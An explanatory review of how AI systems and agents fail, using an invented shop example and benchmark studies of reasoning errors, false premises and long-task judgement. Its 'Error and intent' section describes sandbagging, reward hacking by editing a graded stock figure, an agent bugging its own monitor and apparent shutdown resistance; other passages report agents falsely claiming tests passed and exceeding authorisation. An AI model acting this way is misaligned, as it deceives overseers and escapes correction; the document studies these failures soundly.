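# How AI systems fail: faulty reasoning, false premises and poor judgement over long tasks

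## Where an answer or a plan can go wrong

An AI system can go wrong in what it takes to be true, how it reasons from there, or what it chooses to do. The damage may look much the same in each case, but engineers trying to prevent another failure need to know where the error began, as does anyone deciding how far to trust the system with a task.

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text until it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these steps a chain of thought and note that they can make the answer more accurate. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as searching the web or placing an order, reading the result, and choosing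 again. Software around the model connects it to its tools and stored notes. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and the software records each step so that people can check afterwards what the agent saw and did. Runs can last a minute or cover months of simulated time.

### Premise, inference and judgement

A premise is anything a system takes to be true when it reasons or acts. A user may have stated it, a tool may have returned it, or the system may have assumed it implicitly. ("Belief" is a convenient word for this, and it implies nothing about an inner life.) An inference is the step from premises to a conclusion. Engineers also use "inference" in a different sense, to mean running a trained model, which is how the glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it.

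Logicians have long distinguished faulty reasoning from false premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "Every order placed before noon ships the same day; this order was placed at 10 a.m. today; so it ships today" is a valid argument. If the warehouse has switched to next-day shipping, the argument is still valid but no longer sound. An invalid argument can also reach a true conclusion by luck.

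Judgement is harder to fit into this scheme. It means choosing goals, priorities and actions where no rule settles the choice, including when to change course and when to stop. For example, a company's accounts don't determine whether it should spend money now or keep it in reserve, and two competent managers may read the same accounts and choose differently. Some choices are still plainly bad, so a plan can ruin whoever follows it even if its premises are true and its sums are correct.

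### A shop that fails three ways

In an invented example, an agent keeps a shop stocked with one product. The shop sells 20 units a day and a delivery takes 14 days, so the shop needs 20 × 14 = 280 units to keep selling while it waits.

In one version, the agent reasons badly from true premises. It has both figures right, 20 sales a day and 14 days, but multiplies them wrongly and orders 208 instead of 280. The stock runs out after a little over ten days, and the shelf is empty for the rest of the fortnight.

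In another version, the agent works out 280 correctly but wrongly assumes that a delivery of 280 units has already arrived, so it orders nothing. By the time the shelf is empty, any new order will take two weeks to arrive. The agent's reasoning is valid, because ordering nothing would be sensible if the goods were in the stockroom, but it is unsound because they aren't there.

Now suppose the agent knows exactly what is in the stockroom, does the sum correctly, and has the rent and its due date in its notes. It notices that the supplier gives a discount on orders of 2,800 units, which the shop would sell in 140 days without any spoiling. The agent spends all the shop's cash on the order. The rent falls due before the shop has made any of that money back, and the shop closes. The agent made a bad decision even though every figure it used was right.

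### What a score leaves out

The shop fails in all three runs. An evaluator who records only whether it stayed open gives each run a zero, and nobody can tell from the scores how the runs differed.

Evaluators often test AI systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and report the share completed. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) argues that a model's 75% accuracy does not show whether the failures in the other 25% are random or systematic, easy to recover from or catastrophic. Scoring each skill separately is of limited help. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) drew together 27 papers on the limitations of agents and found that competence at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success at the whole. For example, high scores for arithmetic and for reading stock records would not have prevented the shop's purchase of 2,800 units.

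A run can also pass despite a mistake. If sales happen to drop to 14 a day for the fortnight, the shop needs only 196 units, so the mistaken order of 208 covers it and the run counts as a success. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) make the general point in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* that a correct action does not show that the model understood what it had read.

Agents can also reach the goal while causing damage that the goal check does not cover. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests eleven models on 201 office-style tasks. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 pairings of model and task, and in 15.2% they caused collateral damage, meaning that they went beyond what the user had authorised. Because some tasks were ambiguous, the fairer figure comes from the 156 unambiguous ones, where 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal also did damage. A check of the final state alone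 would have passed all of those runs.

A second language model asked to grade an agent's work can misjudge whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes "corrupt success", where the outcome looks right but the agent may have broken a policy to get there, from "false success", where the agent says it has finished but hasn't. The models used as judges were poor at catching false success, and confident wording misled them regardless of the actual outcome.

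### Different tests and different repairs

An evaluator tests whether the shop's agent can do the calculation by giving it the correct figures and asking only for the quantity. If the agent answers 208, sending multiplications to a calculator may be enough to fix the error.

The agent that relied on a nonexistent delivery would pass that test, because its arithmetic is correct. To catch its error, the evaluator needs a probe, which is a separate question about one particular fact, such as how many units are in the stockroom now. Someone then compares the answer with a count of the shelves. The repair might be to correct the stock record or require the agent to confirm a delivery before relying on it, since the agent's reasoning doesn't need fixing.

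The agent that went for the discount passes both tests, and neither a calculator nor a better database would have changed what it did. An evaluator can see its mistake only by following the shop's cash over weeks and comparing the purchase with the agent's other options. A cap on how much cash a single order may use would have kept the shop open, but it might not improve the agent's judgement on decisions that no cap covers.

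Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction in real systems, studying fast models that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. If such a model has misread the situation, they argue for examining how the software presents the situation to the model, or how much text the model can take in. If it read everything correctly and still chose badly, the decision is at fault. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases by the accuracy of the final action. Nor can they simply read the explanation when a model does write one, because, as the same paper notes, it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

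*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends retries and fallback tools for tool errors, better prompts for reasoning errors, and hard limits in the software for endless loops. For hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, it recommends grounding, which ties what the model writes to an outside source. The book also warns that one visible failure often involves several of these problems. For example, a tool breaks, the agent reasons badly while trying to recover, and it ends up in a loop.

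Grading a plan separately from its execution narrows the search further. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a low planning score indicates a fault in the plan, such as a missing constraint or an invalid choice of tool, while a high planning score with poor results suggests a fault in the execution. But a plan can also go wrong in a way that no single step reveals. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) therefore scores whole runs as well as steps, to catch problems such as redundant tool calls, parts of the goal that the agent never got to, and drift away from the stated plan. Checking only the steps would miss the mistake in the bulk purchase, because the agent read the price list, checked the balance and placed a valid order, and each of those steps looks correct on its own.

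### Where the boundaries blur

The agent's false belief that the delivery had arrived could have several causes. If the stock database was wrong, the agent reasoned well from bad information. If the supplier's message read "dispatched" and the agent took that to mean "delivered", a bad inference created the false premise, and every later step was valid. If the agent could have checked the stockroom but decided not to, the failure looks more like poor judgement about what is worth checking.

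Errors similar to the "dispatched" case occur in practice. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests what agents report after a tool has failed. A model may claim "the tests pass" when the test runner crashed, or "I verified the page" when the browser timed out. Once such an unsupported claim is in the agent's notes, later steps can treat it as an established fact. The type of failure then depends on which step one looks at, which is one reason some researchers label runs step by step.

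Published classifications of agent failures differ on where to put false beliefs, and several put them under reasoning. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a "Reasoning" group that includes missing, wrong and overlooked context as well as failures to follow instructions. *UniACE* (2026) sorts failed runs into six categories, none of them for false beliefs. A run in which the agent acts on one would presumably count as a "reasoning deficit", defined as an action that is formally valid but logically inconsistent with the goal. That definition fits the phantom delivery badly, because ordering nothing was consistent with the goal given what the agent believed.

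*MemGen* (2025) gives "False Belief" a separate category, for agents that reason from inaccurate assumptions about their surroundings, the user or the task. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) instead treats logical fallacies in planning as a form of hallucination. Bengio and colleagues list hallucination and basic reasoning failure as separate reliability problems.

None of these schemes is necessarily wrong, but they divide failures differently, so percentages from different studies can't be compared directly. A finding that most failures are "reasoning failures" could describe agents that can't multiply, or agents that multiply correctly but use the wrong stock figures. Albayaydh and colleagues started from more than sixty named error categories in a set of 27 papers and grouped them by the stage at which the agent fails. They concede that another team might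 have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

### Error and intent

Everything so far assumes an agent that is trying to keep the shop open, but some harmful behaviour has another origin. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. In their example, an agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. In the terms used above, the agent lacked a premise. Misalignment is harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent.

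Shah and colleagues admit that they use "knowingly" very broadly in that definition. It covers learned "instinctive" biases, and even systems that learned in training to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. They also say that their risk areas overlap. Still, the distinction between mistakes and misalignment changes the response. Against mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, staged deployment and automatic checks on actions. For a misaligned system, they recommend monitoring and access controls like those a company would use against an untrusted insider.

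There is a similar distinction between a lie and an error. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss work that defines lying as a model stating something it believes to be false. By this definition, the agent with the phantom delivery was wrong about the stock but did not lie.

An agent could also cause each of the shop's failures without being honestly mistaken about anything. Bengio and colleagues describe sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, potentially to avoid restrictions. A sandbagging agent could order 208 units even though it can work out the correct figure of 280. They also describe reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the job. If the evaluator grades the agent on the stock figure in the database, the agent can edit that figure. The database then shows 280 units while the stockroom is empty, as might also happen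 after an honest mix-up about a delivery.

The same bulk purchase could also come from an agent that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. In an experiment described in the same report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A shop agent whose training happened to reward full stockrooms might buy 2,800 units for a similar reason. Its invoice would be identical to that of the agent in the original example, which pursued the right goal badly.

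Inferring the cause of a model's behaviour is therefore difficult. *Model Incrimination* notes that a worrying action can have a harmless cause, such as confusion, and provides six test environments in which researchers can practise telling the difference. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine a coding agent that has put a bug into the code that monitors it. This looks like sabotage, but the agent may have been confused or made a mistake, and the right fix depends on which. Changing the instructions sometimes gives a clue. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes one apparent case of a model resisting shutdown to a misreading of which task came first, because the resistance vanished once the researchers spelled out the priority. One commenter on that work objected that the model may well see the use of avoiding shutdown but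 not find it compelling enough to override an explicit order.

Concluding that a model was confused can be as hasty as concluding that it was scheming. In a later comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one of its authors stood by the post's claim about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but backed away from its conclusion about OpenAI's o3. The author wrote that confusion about what the user wanted fitted all the evidence on o3 so far, but that this explanation was still "far from conclusive".

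## Faulty reasoning from correct information

The shop agent that calculated 20 × 14 as 208 had all the information it needed. Errors like this are the easiest kind to study, because an evaluator can write a problem that supplies every fact needed, work out the answer in advance and compare it with the model's. Most of the evidence therefore comes from school arithmetic, competition mathematics and puzzles. Many of the best-known experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have overtaken, so their scores are out of date, but their methods for catching errors have dated less.

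### What the errors look like

The simplest kind of faulty reasoning is a step that doesn't follow. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracted a full turn of 360° to get 208°. It then applied a false rule, that cos θ always equals cos(180° − θ), and arrived at cos 28°. The two cosines actually have opposite signs, and the correct answer is 152.

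A solver can also leave out a condition. One question in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call. The call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes, $0.50 a minute until the 25th and $0.30 a minute after that, with 25% off any bill over $10. The charges come to $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, and the discount reduces the total to $18. A solver that leaves out the discount answers $24, although its arithmetic is correct.

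Irrelevant details can also lead models to wrong answers. In another question from the same paper, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Execution slips are common in long calculations, where a model can use the right method but get one of the many steps wrong. The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt by a small model, Qwen3-4B, that was correct up to move 22.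 Move 23 broke the rules, about 40 more invalid moves followed, and at move 63 its output stated that all the disks had reached the target peg.

The hardest error to spot is a gap in an otherwise persuasive proof. Suppose a proof contains the line "take the smallest positive number with this property" and every later step follows correctly. Some sets of positive numbers, such as the positive fractions, have no smallest member, so the proof must first show that this one does. Otherwise, everything after that line depends on an unproven assumption, and a reader following the argument may not notice.

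Real solutions don't always fit into one of these types. Zheng and colleagues list mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors, but they did not make their annotators choose between them, because they considered sorting errors this way intractable.

### Changing the question but not the reasoning

A model can answer a question correctly because it worked out the answer or because its training data contained a very similar question. An evaluator can distinguish the two by changing a problem's superficial details while keeping the required reasoning the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, did this with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 different ways, and tested 25 models on the 5,000 questions this produced.

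Accuracy varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Changing the numbers in a question lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on the typical variant, which could mean that some of the originals had leaked into the training data.

This part of the result is less certain than the paper's reputation suggests. GPT-4o scored almost the same on the originals (95.0%) and the variants (94.9%). Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to the statistical test in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), and *GSM-Symbolic* concedes in its appendix that the differences are not statistically significant under their assumptions.

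The team also made the questions harder by adding conditions, as in the phone call example. Separately, they added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer, like the one about the small kiwis. The table gives the average accuracy of four of the models in per cent.

| Model | Reworded questions | Two more conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
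| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

These drops are far too large for their statistical significance to be in doubt. They also show that difficulty with extra conditions and difficulty with irrelevant clauses are separate weaknesses, since o1-preview handled the extra conditions but still lost 15 points when an irrelevant clause was added. Worked examples didn't reliably help. In one version, the prompt contained eight solved variants of the same question without the irrelevant clause, and most of the models tested still did about as badly.

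Some of the clauses are more ambiguous than the one about the kiwis. One question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong as the question is written, but a person might well assume the donation mattered. Such questions partly test how a model interprets the questioner's intent.

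The evidence from Mirzadeh and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that models match patterns from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. A model that habitually subtracts the small kiwis from the total, perhaps because (as they suggest) its training problems rarely contained irrelevant facts, could still reason properly on other problems.

In a later survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish plain failure from performance that looks adequate but changes when someone rephrases the question. They collect studies in which models answered differently because the same information came in another order or a logically equivalent question was worded differently. They also report that earlier information interferes with the retrieval of later updates much more in models than in people, which is one way a model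 could lose track of a condition. Their definition of a reasoning failure includes factual errors, so it is broader than what this section means by faulty inference.

The causes are less certain. Song and colleagues cite work that traces the failures to the attention mechanism, the part of the model that weighs pieces of the text against each other. According to this work, the mechanism spreads its focus too thinly on complex tasks. Other work attributes the failures to training on predicting the next word, which rewards a likely continuation whether or not it follows logically. Fixes tend to work only in specific contexts, and a bias that developers have reduced in one often comes back in another.

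Rewording a problem can show that a model's answers are unstable, but not which step went wrong. It also misses mistakes that the model makes on every version, because the answers look stable.

### Marking every step

Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions that twelve openly available models had written to problems from four sets, ranging from GSM8K to Olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict, and the team discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed.

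They threw out about 30%. The first three readers agreed less than half the time even on the faulty solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The benchmark therefore leans towards errors that experts can agree on, which may not include subtle gaps in proofs.

The experts stopped at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. If a solver works out x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give a wrong answer.

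Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step in the GSM8K portion, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. So on the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions that an examiner with only the answer key would have marked correct were faulty. These figures come from 2024 models and a deliberately balanced sample, so they don't estimate how often current systems do this. But checking only the final answer misses these errors whatever their exact rate. Zheng and colleagues point out that this also affects training, because a developer who rewards a model for correct final answers also rewards any faulty reasoning that happens to reach them.

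Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using models to do the marking. In 2024 this worked only moderately well. Specialised models trained to score individual steps did poorly on harder problem sets, and general models did better when simply asked to criticise a solution.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A simulator can check every step of a puzzle solution by replaying the moves and reporting the first illegal one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used four puzzles that they could enlarge gradually, including the Tower of Hanoi. They mainly tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, and collected 25 attempts from each model at each puzzle size.

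As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference, which suggests the models had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them.

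In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied within days that the experiment had measured the wrong thing. The most damaging objection was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their (human) agents share a boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there too. When the boat holds three and there are six or more pairs, the puzzle has no solution. The Apple team had included such cases and scored the models as failing them.

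Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output length. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each answer has a maximum length. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens a move, listing all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen admitted running too few trials for firm statistics.

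The argument that models failed because they reached their output limit was first based on a wrong estimate. The first version of the reply assumed that models write out the whole move list again at every step, which would exhaust a limit of 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the failures began. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected estimate puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen then suggested that models cut their answers short before they have to, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

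In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs (calling them less suitable, not impossible) and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main claim and reported that, with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. This is the strongest point in their favor, because cutting a list short would leave moves out but would not put a large disk on a small one.

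An independent replication supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing they used only solvable cases, and the model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that held four. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. They ran only ten trials per setting on one model, so the exact thresholds don't mean much, but size alone clearly didn't determine how hard a puzzle was.

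The part of the original claim that still stands is narrower than the paper's title. The models of mid-2025 could state the method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry it out by hand for a couple of hundred moves. Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow programs because they wanted to test whether models could carry out the method themselves, and they compared this rule to a mathematics exam where the student must integrate by hand. The rule is fair for that purpose, but a program is the better choice for someone who only needs the puzzle solved.

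### Proofs that a computer can check

A simulator works for puzzles because the rules are few and exact. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, makes similar checking possible for mathematics in general. The author writes the theorem and each step of the argument in a formal notation, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows. It would reject the proof about the smallest positive number at the line that assumes such a number exists.

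Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that a proof that passes Lean's checks is trustworthy as long as the problem was translated into Lean correctly. It assembled a set of 68 open problems stated in Lean, 18 of them translated by an AI system, and warns that the set may contain errors. If a theorem is about all even numbers but the Lean version mistakenly covers only multiples of four, Lean will accept a correct proof of the weaker theorem. Only someone who compares the two statements will see that the original problem is still open.

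This matters because models now write proofs of results that nobody has proved before, so there is no known proof to check them against. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. By August the company had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, this time with Lean versions of the proofs. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each result, but did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

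On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger batch of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues and promises to fix them quickly.

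The first corrections came the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. A sign error is the same sort of mistake as the false cosine rule, but very few people could catch one in these proofs. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, so mathematicians still have to check most of them by reading carefully.

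Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is about 2.4%, but that is not an error rate. Some of the revisions may have been clarifications, and one day is very little time for review. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that reviewing a major result usually takes months or years. It also says that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so they show little about how often the model was wrong across all 4,000 problems, or whether it could tell when it was. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

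### What a near-perfect score shows

Leading models were already scoring about 95% on GSM8K in 2024. The Free Press Journal reports that by October 2026, OpenAI was expanding its tests on open problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to distinguish better models from worse ones.

Scores like these make it hard to argue that language models cannot reason at all. The Lean-checked proofs make it harder still, because a new proof in which every step follows is a valid argument, whatever process produced it.

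A model may score well on a fixed set of questions partly because they were in its training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. Training data that included the 2024 questions would explain this, but the researchers raise it only as a possibility.

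AI systems that can solve hard problems may still fail at easier ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that some systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

Competition problems are also written to have an answer and to contain everything the solver needs, usually with nothing extra. When *GSM-Symbolic* added irrelevant clauses to problems that were still complete and solvable, o1-preview's accuracy fell by 15 points. Newer models may well ignore such clauses, but a score on well-posed problems does not measure how they would handle a question that left out a number they needed.

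## False and missing premises in the request

Unlike competition problems, real requests often leave out something the answer needs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. Other requests contain something untrue, such as a false theorem or two figures that can't both be right. Unless the model notices the flaw and points it out, its answer will be wrong or baseless, however well it reasons.

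### When a premise is missing

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define the missing-premise problem formally. Let P be the premises given with a question Q, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that follow logically from P. A well-posed question has exactly one such answer, so |F(P, Q)| = 1. Removing one premise from P leaves a smaller set, P′. This creates a missing-premise problem if P′ no longer determines a single answer, that is, if |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1.

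Suppose the shopkeeper, who sells 20 units a day, asks a model how many units will cover the 14-day wait for a delivery. The answer is 280. If the shopkeeper forgets to give the delivery time, the question has no single answer, because a one-day wait would need 20 units and a thirty-day wait 600. Leaving out a fact that the calculation doesn't use, such as the shop's address, doesn't make the question defective, because the answer is still 280.

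A false premise is an error in what the request says. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of 50 books in which half are English, 10% are German and the rest are Spanish, but later gives the German share as 20%. The first figure gives 20 Spanish books and the second gives 15. A model that picks one figure without comment makes a decision that the user should make.

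### Longer answers that miss the gap

Fan and colleagues built four sets of defective questions. One set has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", and another has 300 questions that combine the story from one elementary-school problem with the question from another. They made the other two sets by removing a necessary condition from each of 582 GSM8K problems and 58 competition problems. They counted a response as abstaining if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The table shows some of the GSM8K results, with lengths in tokens.

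| Model | Length, sound question | Length, defective question | Abstained, defective question | Abstained, sound question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 0.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 0.3% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The reasoning models (all but GPT-4o in this table) wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and most of them abstained less often than GPT-4o. But o1 abstained more often than any other model on this set, so training a model to reason doesn't have to make it abstain less. GPT-4o still missed more than half of the gaps. On the competition problems, GPT-4o abstained 15.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 3.8%.

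Much of the extra text consisted of rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the GSM8K questions were solvable in 95.5% of its responses, on average around the second step, but it usually still answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can partly recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

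An expression of doubt is weak evidence that a model has recognised a false or missing premise. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as well as in the final answer, they got more false alarms on sound questions. The problem was worst for models such as s1, which its developers had trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Some of the doubts that Fan and colleagues counted may come from a similar habit.

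*AbstentionBench* covers much more than mathematics, drawing on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises or missing context, and others have outdated or purely subjective answers. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average and did worse even on mathematics and science. Giving one of them more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another. Model size made almost no difference to abstention among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model that judged the responses was right only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

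### Proofs of false theorems

Some false premises are impossible to spot without doing the mathematics. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used GPT-5-mini to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false theorems. In one problem, the solver has to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. In the altered version, the solver has to show that the difference is 40, which is false. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined the statements, leaving 504.

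GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still "proved" 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, which they define as uncritically accepting a user's incorrect statements as facts. However, the model may have failed to find the flaw rather than deferred to the user, as the word "sycophancy" implies.

Checking whether the model could solve the original problem helps separate these explanations. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions when it couldn't solve the original and 21.5% when it could. Lack of ability therefore seems to explain part of GPT-5's failures. It explains little for Grok-4, whose rates were 45.6% and 41.0%. These comparisons rely on another model to grade the original proofs, and it makes some mistakes.

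In a further experiment, the researchers asked each model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from the benchmark, and then asked for a proof. Models accepted false theorems up to 15.6 percentage points more often when the theorems appeared to be their own.

### Noticing a flaw without being told to look

A model may be able to find a flaw in a request but not look for one unless the user asks. Li and colleagues tested this with PCBench, a benchmark of 1,200 mathematics problems, each in a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises.

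o4-mini pointed out 4.0% of the flaws without the instruction, the lowest rate of the 15 models, and 74.2% with it, the second highest. GPT-4.1 went from 28.2% to 73.2%, and DeepSeek-V3, the best model without the instruction, went from 40.5% to 68.8%. A test that included the instruction would therefore make o4-mini look much safer than it is for users who don't know that anything is wrong.

The models were best at catching a statement that directly contradicted another, and worst at catching an error in a partial solution they were given to continue.

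A developer can include the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without many more false alarms. In *BrokenMath*, telling the model to validate the problem first cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.1 points. Most of the improvement across models came from answers that proved the correct theorem without telling the user that the stated one was false, so the user could still believe it.

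Models also fail to report flaws that they have already noticed. In one PCBench problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long. The problem states that Mariah used a quarter of a skein, which is 91 yards, but also that she used 182 yards. Her grandmother used half a skein. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "So that contradicts", then dismissed the quarter as a distraction. Its final answer gave their combined total as 364 yards and didn't mention the conflict. If the quarter was correct, the total should have been 273 yards.

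*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how often this happens in a setting closer to ordinary use. Its benchmark has 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports equipment and books. Each comes with the data the model is supposed to rely on. For example, one user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the data doesn't include font sizes. Seven of the eleven models provided readable reasoning. When their reasoning identified a flaw, the final answer omitted it 26.9% of the time.

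Overall, the eleven models pointed out 51.5% of the flaws, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pointed out 60.0%. They caught 76.8% of requests that depended on unavailable information but only 10.0% of those that left out a necessary detail. The 10.0% figure may exaggerate the problem, because the benchmark counts a request as defective if it leaves several suitable candidates, and a shop assistant can reasonably answer a vague request by suggesting a few products.

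The models that provided their reasoning also did badly on the requests where they reasoned longest. They pointed out 38.9% of the flaws in the longest tenth of each model's responses, compared with 62.9% in the tenth where they did best. This may simply be because difficult requests produce longer reasoning. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the model, the dataset, the type of flaw and the amount of text in the request, detection increased with length and then levelled off. But the share of answers that detected the flaw, identified its cause and handled it well still declined at the longest lengths.

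### Why a test needs sound questions

A model that called every question flawed would be useless, but it would score 100% on a test with only flawed questions. Evaluators therefore need to include sound questions, ideally ones identical to the flawed ones except for the flaw.

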